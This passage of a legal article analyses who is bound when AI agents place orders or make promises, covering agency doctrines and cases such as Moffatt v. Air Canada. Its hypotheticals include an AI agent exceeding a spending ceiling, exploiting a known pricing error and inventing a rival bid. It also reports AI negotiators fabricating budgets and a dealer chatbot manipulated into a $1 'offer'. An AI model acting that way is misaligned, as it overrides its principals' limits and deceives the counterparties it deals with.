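- Under § 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person". The official comment includes the acts of the person's electronic agent.
- Under § 10, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10, can sometimes undo the transaction. The system must have offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, and the individual must report it promptly, deal properly with anything received and not have benefited from it.

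Section 10 doesn't help the distributor, whose own software placed the order and sent it to the seller unaltered. The distributor would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. When only one party is mistaken, US courts generally release it from the contract only if the other party had reason to know of the mistake or caused it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The $80,000 order meets none of these conditions.

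The UETA's drafters were thinking of software confined to its preset programming, but they foresaw that AI might produce electronic agents that act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They expected courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. This makes it hard to argue that the statute excludes AI agents, but it leaves open how their autonomy should affect attribution.

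The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) leaves a similar gap. A court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act has no test for attribution. The distributor could argue that a court should fill the gap with agency law, and that an order beyond the AI agent's authority is not attributable to the distributor.

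### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

The rules on mistake become harder to apply when software makes the decisions on both sides. In the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the trading firm B2C2 used software to place orders on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of the software, wanted it to keep running even if the exchange had too few orders to take prices from. He therefore added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

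In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the exchange's market-making orders, and the program lost access to outside prices. Six days later the exchange's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was now B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for about 3,092 bitcoin. The ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

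Quoine argued that the two customers had entered the contracts by mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of their mistake. The majority rejected this defence and held Quoine liable for breach of contract. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges asked what its programmer knew. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that an algorithm of this kind stays within the parameters its programmer sets.

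According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the majority asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the software's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. They considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed. *Algorithmic Contracts*, on the Singapore Law Review's website, notes that someone who learned of a likely mistake and kept the software running to exploit it would also fail the test. The court found that Boonen had not planned for anyone to trade by mistake. Jonathan Mance dissented and would have let a court set aside a contract if the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person.

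The majority's test works badly for AI agents. Boonen chose the number 10, but nobody at the distributor or the developer chose to buy 1,000 units at $80. The engineers who trained the model knew nothing about these parts, and the employee who wrote the system prompt knew only the general task. It is also unclear which of them counts as the programmer.

The test could also reward companies for not reading their agents' logs. Suppose a fault causes the seller's sales software to offer the $80 parts for $8. The distributor's AI agent notes in its log that the price is probably an error, and orders 1,000 units before anyone corrects it. If a human buyer had written that note, the seller would have a strong case for escaping the contract. But if a court considers only what humans at the distributor knew, the distributor may keep a $72,000 windfall because nobody read the log in time. Extending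 the inquiry up to the moment of contract helps little when the agent places the order seconds after writing the note.

Mance's approach suits AI agents better because a court can ask whether a reasonable buyer would have recognised $8 as an error. The court does not have to find a programmer or attribute knowledge to the software.

### The UNCITRAL rule on unexpected actions

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) takes a similar approach. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted it in 2024. The model law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, but has no force in a country until the legislature enacts it.

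Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions to a person. Without such an agreement, article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system to take that action, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

Article 8 then limits what the other party can do with an unexpected action. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party cannot rely on it if two conditions hold:

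- The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The price of the $8 parts was so obviously wrong that the distributor would probably lose its windfall if the seller could not have anticipated the fault. With the $80,000 order, a distributor that put its ceiling only in a system prompt should perhaps expect a language model to exceed it occasionally. If it had bought a payment tool meant to block larger orders, it could more plausibly argue that the order was unforeseeable. It would still have to satisfy the second condition, and the seller could not have seen from the order that anything was wrong.

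The seller might know about the ceiling if the AI agent mentioned it while negotiating. But in Gervais and Nay's simulated negotiations, AI agents made up budget ceilings as a tactic, and human buyers do this too. A seller who hears "I can't go above $50,000" and then receives an order for $80,000 could reasonably conclude that the ceiling was a bluff.

### When the other side refuses to deal with AI agents

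Even if the distributor had authorised the order, the seller might not accept orders from AI agents. Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company, raises this problem. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that using it breached Amazon's terms. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

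In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken two laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. On this view, permission from customers could not replace permission from Amazon.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision on August 4. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, but Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for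 statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

The court held that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity. It did not hold that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal, and it expressly left open tort claims and Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley also notes that the result might differ for an AI agent that has more autonomy or that contacts a website directly from the AI company's servers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity.

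Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, with a notice that access by an unauthorised AI agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

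The notice points to the user as the party in breach. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* also suggests that users may be the more appropriate target under agency law, because a principal answers for an agent's conduct. The distributor cannot give its AI agent more permission than the distributor has. If the seller's terms ban AI agents, the distributor could breach them by placing the order through one, whatever the order's size.

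### Whether the $50,000 ceiling still matters

If the seller's terms don't ban AI agents, the seller should win its claim for the $80,000 order under the electronic contracting rules. The order could form a contract without human review, the software's act counts as the distributor's under the UETA's comments, and the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

The wording of the statutes allows the distributor to argue that an unauthorised order is not attributable to it. A court is unlikely to accept that argument for an ordinary commercial order. Even if it did, the seller could still rely on apparent authority or ratification.

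The ceiling matters more if the seller knows about it. The distributor could state in its supply agreements that any order of $50,000 or more needs a named employee's confirmation. A seller who had signed such an agreement could hardly rely on an unconfirmed $80,000 order, and article 7 of the Model Law expressly lets parties agree on such a procedure. A rule that ignores secret ceilings gives companies a reason to write these clauses and to enforce the limit in the payment tool. Otherwise, a company could rely on a sentence in a system prompt and leave sellers to bear the loss when the software does not follow it.

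## Apparent authority and what AI agents say to third parties

Agency law deals with secret spending limits through the doctrine of apparent authority. In an 1891 article that Barnes (2021) quotes, Oliver Wendell Holmes justified the doctrine on the ground that a principal who employs an agent makes the public "understand him to have given the agent certain powers".

### What the third party has to believe

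Under § 2.03 of the Restatement, quoted in Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), an agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority to act for the principal and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's words or conduct.

A principal's manifestation can be a job title, a desk in the returns department, or a history of paying for an agent's orders without complaint. The agent's own claims are not enough, so a stranger who says he buys parts for the distributor does not bind the distributor.

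Software complicates this last rule. Suppose the AI agent tells a customer, "I can approve refunds of up to $1,000." If a clerk made that claim, it would not by itself create apparent authority, because the clerk is not the principal. But if the software is the distributor's instrument, the claim is arguably the distributor's own statement. A court that extends apparent authority to AI agents should probably keep the rule for human agents and look at where the distributor put the software and what work it assigned, because otherwise the software could expand its own authority by making a false claim.

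Estoppel, under § 2.05, covers cases where the principal made no such manifestation. According to Open Casebook's *Estoppel*, the principal must have either intentionally or carelessly caused the third party's mistaken belief, or known about it and not taken reasonable steps to correct it. Unlike apparent authority, estoppel also requires the third party to have changed position to their detriment, for example by paying or shipping goods.

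In *Hoddeson v. Koos Bros.* (1957), a woman buying furniture paid cash to a man who seemed to be a salesman in the store but was probably an impostor. A New Jersey court held that the store could be liable by estoppel if it had carelessly let him operate there. A modern equivalent would be a company that knows a fake support chatbot is using its name and does nothing. English courts treat apparent authority as a kind of estoppel, so an English claimant has to show reliance under either doctrine.

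Section 7.08 extends apparent authority to torts. A principal is vicariously liable if an agent commits a tort while dealing with a third party, apparently on the principal's behalf, and the agent's apparent authority makes the tort possible or helps to conceal it. The usual examples are fraud, misrepresentation and defamation. The agent need not be an employee or intend to benefit the principal. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers at a standards body used its name to suggest that a competitor's safety device was dangerous. The US Supreme Court applied the same principle to antitrust law and held the body liable. Section 7.08 still requires the agent to have committed a tort, which is hard to establish when the agent is software.

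### The refund and the order

The distributor put its AI agent in a chat window on its website and let it answer questions about returns. A customer would expect the agent, like a person at a returns desk, to be able to approve a $600 refund. A policy in an internal manual does not make that belief unreasonable. If the distributor prints the policy on every invoice, a garage that buys parts every week will find it harder to claim that it believed the promise.

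The promise must also satisfy contract law. If the AI agent offered the refund before the sale, the promise was part of the bargain. If it offered the refund afterwards, the customer gave nothing in return, and courts do not usually enforce such promises. But § 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in every state except Louisiana, lets the parties modify a contract of sale without a new payment or promise. The customer therefore has a good claim to the $600 either way.

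The seller's claim for the $80,000 order is similar. The distributor gave its AI agent a purchasing account and a company email address, and the seller never saw the $50,000 limit. If the two companies regularly did business on this scale, the seller could reasonably believe that the order was authorised. The claim would be weaker if the AI agent had ordered $2,000 of parts each week for a year and then asked for $80,000 of parts to be sent to a new address, because a careful seller would telephone someone at the distributor before shipping that order.

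The difference between apparent authority and estoppel matters if the distributor cancels an hour later, before the seller has packed anything. The seller has a binding contract under apparent authority, but it cannot rely on estoppel because it has not changed its position to its detriment.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On November 11, 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to a page stating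 that customers could not claim it after travelling.

Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back. An employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the two had discussed claiming it later. Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

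Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The words "separate legal entity" are Rivers's paraphrase, though later accounts, including *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), often attribute them to the airline. Air Canada's actual argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had spoken to a person, since companies are regularly liable for what their representatives tell customers.

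Rivers did not rely on apparent authority. He decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, a tort with five elements:

- The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- The reliance caused a loss.

He treated the statement as the airline's own because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He also found negligence, noting that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another, or why they should have to check. The airline gave no information about the chatbot, and nobody examined how Air Canada had built or tested it, so the finding of negligence was based on little more than the wrong answer. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a possible trend towards "effectively holding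 companies strictly liable" for what chatbots on their websites tell customers.

Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, or C$812.02 in all. (Rivers gave the price of the two tickets as C$1,630.36. They add up to C$1,640.36, so the damages seem to be C$10 too low.)

*Moffatt* is weak authority for any broader proposition. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, as the law firm Lerners notes. Moffatt had no lawyer, and the airline relied on terms in its tariff without filing a copy of them. In a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially".

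Moffatt bought the tickets because of what the chatbot wrote. If the distributor's customer had already bought the parts when the AI agent promised the refund, the promise caused no loss, and a claim like Moffatt's would fail. *When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) explains that English misrepresentation law has a similar limit, because the false statement must induce the other party to enter into the contract. But a customer who relies on apparent authority is enforcing the promise itself, so does not need to show negligence or loss. If the AI agent had instead wrongly told the customer that a part fitted a particular engine, misrepresentation might be the more natural claim.

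### Later decisions in Germany

DLA Piper found no similar US decision as of June 2026. Even without such a decision, some states may limit companies' defences. In 2025 California enacted AB 316, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

In one of several German court cases, a beauty clinic, Aesthetify, had a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. In April 2025 the chatbot told a user that the clinic's two managing directors, who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had that qualification. In later answers it gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued under unfair competition law and won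 in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on May 12, 2026.

The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody had decided to give those answers. It added that an outside firm had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's texts, which contained no false claims about the two doctors. The court held that the chatbot was merely a technical means by which the clinic communicated, so its answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct. The court cited as evidence of control that, after the complaint, the clinic had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist".

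The clinic also argued that consumers know that chatbots make mistakes. The court replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have installed the chatbot if its customers distrusted it. The decision is not final. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the clinic has permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

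Two weeks later a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious practices, and linked it to companies with which it had no connection. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the first source the overview cited was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publisher.

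German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court asked whether a reasonable user would think that Google had taken responsibility for the content. It held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court added that the publisher would otherwise have no adequate remedy, because it could not sue the linked websites for something they had never published.

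Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that users' ability to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that an overview would be much less useful if nobody could rely on it. The court granted an interim injunction, which does not require fault, and awarded no damages. Security Management reports that Google announced it would appeal.

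In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees the German courts converging on this result, citing Hamm and two rulings from September 2025. A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false claim that an association received government funding (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026). A Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false overview, but PPC Land notes that it dismissed the case because the overview at issue was not false.

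Vetrugno does not mention a Berlin decision of June 1, 2026 that reached the opposite result. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. The court reasoned that users understand this text as a summary of other people's websites, and that the search company only provides the technical framework.

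The distributor is in a weaker position than Google. Even the Berlin court's reasoning would not help it, because a customer would not read "we will refund your $600" in a company's own chat window as a summary of what other websites say. The Munich court's test resembles apparent authority, since it depends on how the company's conduct looks to an outsider. But the publisher was the subject of the statement and never believed it. In the US, its claim would be for defamation, and the relevant apparent-authority rule would be § 7.08.

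### Whether the customer sees an agent at all

DeMott suggests that apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when someone holds out a "non-person tool" to third parties. The approach is attractive because outsiders cannot see a company's instructions or tell whether its software is working properly, so they have only what the company presents to them to go on.

Mik's first objection is that apparent authority requires the third party to perceive two entities, an agent and a principal, and people who use a company's software may perceive only one. Mik doubts that anyone shopping on Amazon would distinguish Amazon from its shopping bot. *Moffatt* supports this, since Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website. The objection is stronger for background software that the customer does not know exists.

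This is a good objection to the doctrine, but it does not help the company. A customer who sees only one entity believes the company itself made the promise and can hold the company to it directly. The customer needs apparent authority only if the software looks like a separate representative. The distributor's seller might well see the software that way if the seller receives emails signed "AI purchasing agent for" the distributor, negotiates with the software for a week and wonders whether the software can commit the distributor to $80,000.

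Mik's second objection is that the doctrine is redundant if the company is already responsible for its tools. That is largely right for an ordinary promise such as the $600 refund, which binds the distributor under either theory. Schneier reaches the same result by arguing that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hired human writers would be liable for their errors, and Schneier sees no reason to excuse it for using AI instead.

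Apparent authority is more useful for deciding when the company is *not* bound. On the instrumentality view, if a third party knew or should have known that the AI agent was exceeding its limits, the company can rely only on contract law, which mostly concerns what someone meant to offer. Apparent authority more directly addresses whether this representative could make this commitment, which is what a seller that has seen a spending limit needs to know.

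### Disclaimers

Suppose the distributor's chat window carries the warning "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information." This warning concerns accuracy, not whether the AI agent can approve refunds, so it should not defeat a claim to an ordinary refund. Air Canada lost even though it had provided a link to the correct policy, and the Munich and Hamm courts rejected the argument that users know AI is unreliable.

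A more specific notice should work: "This assistant cannot approve refunds. An employee will confirm any refund by email." If it appears next to the text box, a customer who reads it cannot reasonably believe that the AI agent's promise is final. The same notice in paragraph 14 of the website's terms of use would be much less effective. The distributor could also undermine the notice by not following it. If the AI agent approves 40 refunds a week and the distributor pays them all without an employee's email, regular customers will have good reason to believe that the AI agent can approve refunds.

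### Tricking the chatbot

In December 2023 a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe SUV, and the chatbot agreed. The visitor had no claim to the car, because he had dictated the words himself and nobody could reasonably believe that a dealer had authorised its chatbot to sell a car for a dollar. The dealer could reach the same result on the instrumentality view by arguing that no reasonable person would have taken the answer as a serious offer.

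Smaller tricks are harder to judge. Customers also tell human clerks sad stories to get refunds, so a customer who gets a $600 refund from the distributor's AI agent this way should be able to keep it if the story is true. But suppose the AI agent refuses four times and agrees when the customer asks the same question a fifth time. If a clerk did that, the customer might think the clerk had asked a manager. A language model's answers to the same question can vary partly by chance, so a customer who keeps asking until they get the answer they want has less reason to believe that the distributor approved it.

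The Hamm court left open whether the clinic would also be responsible for false answers its chatbot gave to leading questions, because the user had asked neutral ones.

### When both sides use AI agents

If the seller also uses an AI agent, that agent may accept the $80,000 order before any person at the seller knows about it. Apparent authority requires the third party to believe that the buyer's agent has authority, and at that moment nobody at the seller has formed any belief about the order. Mik says the doctrine is especially hard to apply when two AI agents deal with each other.

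A court could look for the belief earlier, when an employee of the seller decided to accept automated orders from the distributor's account. That employee presumably believed such orders were authorised, and the distributor's conduct in opening the account and paying its bills would support that belief for orders up to a normal size. For an unusual order, the court would have to ask what a reasonable seller would have believed if it had read the messages its software received. This test is close to Jonathan Mance's approach to mistake in *Quoine*, and it avoids having to decide what software believes.

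The messages could state the limit clearly. Suppose the distributor gives its AI agent a digital credential, a signed file that other companies' software can check, stating that the AI agent may place orders under $50,000 until December 31. The AI agent presents the credential with its $80,000 order. The seller's software can read a limit that comes from the distributor itself, so the seller cannot reasonably believe that the order is authorised. The distributor should not be bound by the contract unless it later ratifies the order.

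The seller's software might ignore the credential. That is unreasonable if sellers in the trade routinely check such files, as it would be for a bank clerk to ignore the amount on a cheque. But if hardly any sellers use the format, the credential doesn't give effective notice of the distributor's limit. The credential should state a daily total as well as a limit per order, to rule out split orders. If it mistakenly gives a limit of $100,000, the seller can rely on that figure whatever the distributor's internal instructions were.

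Credentials could also help when a company withdraws authority. Under § 3.11 of the Restatement, apparent authority can outlast actual authority and ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. A company that dismisses its buyer therefore has to tell its suppliers. If sellers checked an AI agent's credential online before each sale, the company could withdraw the agent's authority with all of them at once.

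### The proposed AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Congress would start to standardise such credentials. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026 (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*), and his office announced the bill's introduction in July (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would give users of online platforms with more than 50 million monthly US customers or subscribers the right to appoint an AI agent to act for them there. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency.

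Within 180 days of enactment, the FTC would have to make rules ensuring that platforms can verify an AI agent's request for access and that users can easily revoke its authority. In the same period the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would have to identify open protocols for several purposes, or write model standards if none exist:

- credentials that limit what an AI agent may do and that the user can revoke
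- checks on an AI agent's identity and registration
- revocation that takes effect in real time
- records of the AI agent's actions that others can audit

An AI agent could not pass its authority to another company's AI system without the user's express and specific permission. Independent bodies could certify AI agents, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that certification would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance. The presumption concerns duties under the Act, so it would not prove that a user had authorised a particular purchase.

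The Act would not cover the distributor's order unless the seller dealt with it through one of these platforms. But smaller sellers could adopt the same NIST standards, and once most of them did, a seller that failed to check a credential would find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. The draft's authentication rules do not settle who pays if an AI agent presents a valid credential with a $50,000 limit and a platform accepts an $80,000 order. A court would have to decide that under contract and agency law, and the platform would have to explain why it ignored a limit that its own systems could read.

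## Ratification of acts an AI agent had no authority to do

If the seller's software ignores the $50,000 limit in the AI agent's credential and accepts the $80,000 order, the seller cannot rely on apparent authority. If the distributor still wants the parts, it can accept the order afterwards by ratifying it. The seller can also invoke ratification by arguing that the distributor has already accepted the order through its conduct. *Ratification* (DeMott, 2009) finds that in the United States the party invoking the doctrine is almost always the third party.

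No court appears to have applied ratification to an AI agent. In April 2026, the law firm Venable wrote in *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* that US courts had not squarely addressed how agency doctrines apply when an AI agent goes wrong. In its Perplexity decision that August, the Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A court would have to start from the rules for human agents.

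### How a principal ratifies

Under § 4.01 of the Restatement, a principal ratifies an act by assenting to it, or by conduct that others can reasonably take as assent. A manager who emails a colleague "fine, keep the order" has ratified it. A company that knows about the order and sells half the parts has probably ratified it too, because it has kept the benefit. US law does not require the principal to tell the seller, but German and South African law require the principal to tell either the seller or the agent.

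Ratification is retroactive (§ 4.02), so the distributor would owe the $80,000 as if it had authorised the order on the day the AI agent sent it. With a human agent, ratification usually also ends the principal's claim against the agent for disobedience, unless the principal ratified only to avoid a loss. In DeMott's example, an agent lends the principal's money without authority, the borrower becomes insolvent, and the principal claims the money in the bankruptcy. That claim does not release the agent. By the same reasoning, a distributor that keeps unwanted parts only to limit its losses should not lose any claim it has against the AI agent's developer.

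The distributor has to ratify all of the order or none of it (§ 4.07). It cannot take 624 units for $49,920 and refuse the other 376, even though the seller may be able to insist on that split. Ratifying the order also makes the distributor responsible for how its AI agent obtained the deal, including any lie the agent told, such as inventing a rival bid of $78 to get the price down to $80.

Under § 4.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the agent must have acted, or claimed to act, on the principal's behalf. English law is narrower and requires the agent to have claimed to act for the principal. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co. v. Durant* (1901), a corn merchant named Roberts had authority to buy wheat for himself and Keighley, Maxsted jointly, up to a certain price. He agreed to buy wheat from Durant at a higher price, in his own name and without mentioning the company. The company approved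 the purchase the next day but later refused the wheat. The House of Lords held that Durant could not sue the company, because Roberts had not claimed to be acting for anyone else.

Under the English rule, the distributor could not ratify an order for parts if the AI agent placed it through an account in its developer's name and the seller thought the developer was the buyer. In the United States it could, because the current Restatement dropped a similar restriction. Section 2.06 of the Restatement also makes an undisclosed principal liable if it has notice of what its agent is doing and does not take reasonable steps to tell the third party the facts, and the third party justifiably relies on the deal to its detriment.

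### Waiting to see where the price goes

DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option, because the principal decides after seeing how the market has moved. Suppose a distributor's AI agent orders 1,000 parts without authority on Monday at $80 each, and the distributor decides on Friday whether to ratify. If the price has risen to $95, the distributor ratifies and gets parts worth $95,000 for $80,000, a gain of $15,000. If the price has fallen to $65, it repudiates the order and avoids a $15,000 loss.

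If the two prices are equally likely, a buyer with a binding contract gains nothing on average, while a buyer that can wait until Friday gains an average of $7,500 at the seller's expense without paying for the option.

The distributor has this option only if the order does not already bind it. If the seller had no way of knowing about the ceiling, the electronic contracting rules or apparent authority would probably bind the distributor from Monday. The option therefore arises mainly when the seller knew or should have known about the ceiling.

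When the price rises, US law gives the seller a good defence. Under § 4.05, ratification comes too late if the seller has already said it is withdrawing. The seller can withdraw on Wednesday simply because another buyer has offered $95, and DeMott finds that this apparently holds even if the seller knew all along that the agent lacked authority. If both companies use software that watches the market, the result may depend on whose message goes out first.

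Under English law, someone who deals with an unauthorized agent cannot escape the contract by withdrawing before the principal ratifies it. In *Bolton Partners v. Lambert* (1889), a company's managing director accepted Lambert's offer without authority. Lambert withdrew the offer, the company then ratified the acceptance, and the Court of Appeal held Lambert to the deal.

Section 4.05 also blocks ratification when changed circumstances would make it unfair to the third party. The usual example is a house that burns down before the buyer ratifies its purchase. A court might not treat a 19% rise in the price of car parts the same way, since both companies know that prices change.

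When the price falls, the distributor wants to repudiate, so these limits on late ratification do not help the seller. The seller has to show that the distributor ratified before Friday. An internal message from Tuesday saying "good price, leave it" could be enough, because US law does not require the distributor to have told anyone outside the company. Under § 4.08, the distributor may also be unable to deny ratification if it led the seller to believe it had ratified and the seller relied on this, for example by turning away another buyer.

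Other legal systems let the seller force a decision on ratification. In Germany, the principal has two weeks to answer a demand, and silence counts as refusal. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, let the third party set a reasonable deadline, after which the principal can no longer ratify, according to Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*. Such a deadline stops the distributor from waiting for the price to rise, but the distributor can still refuse to buy at $80 if the price falls.

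AI agents could make the option much more valuable because they can place so many orders. Suppose an AI agent places 100 unauthorised orders like this one, each for a different part, and 50 of the parts then rise in price while 50 fall. A distributor that keeps the orders for the parts that rose and repudiates the rest gains $750,000, whereas it would gain nothing if it had to keep all 100. The rule against partial ratification does not prevent this, because each order is a separate transaction.

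### What the distributor has to know

Under § 4.06, ratification does not bind a principal that did not know the material facts and was unaware that it did not know them. A distributor that keeps the parts knowing it has left something unchecked bears the risk of what it would have found.

The Ninth Circuit's *Shyriaa Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019) shows how far ratification can extend. Henderson complained that debt collectors repeatedly called her with recorded messages about her student loans, using a number she had not given in connection with the loans. Federal law generally bans automated calls to mobile phones without consent. USA Funds owned the loans but had hired Navient, which had hired the collectors.

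USA Funds had access to Navient's daily, weekly and monthly reports on the collectors' performance. In audits from 2000, 2009 and 2010 it noted improper collection practices and recommended corrective action. Navient kept using the same collectors, and USA Funds did not object.

Two of the three judges held that a jury could find that USA Funds had ratified the calls, either because it knew about them or through "willful ignorance". Willful ignorance required only that USA Funds knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, and kept accepting the loan payments without doing so. The judges contrasted this with *Hodgin v. UTC* (2018), in which manufacturers investigated complaints about their retailers' phone calls and ended their contracts with the offenders.

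Judge Bybee dissented. He thought the audits showed that collectors had called some wrong numbers, but not that they had used automated diallers. USA Funds had also reported the problems it found to Navient and asked for corrections. In his view, the majority had in effect imposed strict liability.

The court sent the case back, so its decision did not establish that USA Funds had ratified anything. The majority's test is also hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction that requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events. A jury following that instruction would have difficulty finding that a principal ratified acts it did not know about, even if it had deliberately avoided learning of them.

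Bybee's point about the audits matters for AI agents. A company that reviews its software's actions will find errors, and it should not be worse off than a company that never looks, or the doctrine could discourage logging. But the majority's view also has merit, because a company that finds the same error in several reviews and changes nothing looks a lot like it has accepted the error.

### Logs, alerts and automatic approval

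Suppose the AI agent records the $80,000 order in a log that nobody opens, and the parts go into the warehouse with the rest of that week's deliveries. The log entry alone should not give the distributor knowledge of the order, because no person there knows about it.

To decide whether the distributor ratified the order, a court should ask what the people there who could have cancelled it knew. The seller might argue that the AI agent knew what it had done and that the law should impute its knowledge to the distributor. But every agent that exceeds its authority knows what it has done, so if that knowledge counted, the knowledge requirement would hardly ever protect a principal.

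The log is more useful as evidence of what those people did. If it shows that the purchasing manager opened the order on Tuesday and spent four minutes on the page, the manager will find it hard to deny having seen the price. Venable warns that AI agents' logs and prompts are a detailed record that an opponent can later use in court.

An alert strengthens the seller's case. Suppose the manager reads on Tuesday that an $80,000 order exceeds the $50,000 limit, and does nothing before the parts arrive on Friday. Venable writes that a company may ratify an unauthorised act if it leaves the act "unchallenged", but DeMott explains that a principal who knows everything and says nothing has not necessarily consented. Silence counts as assent when the other side would reasonably understand it that way, for example because the distributor has always cancelled unwanted orders within a day.

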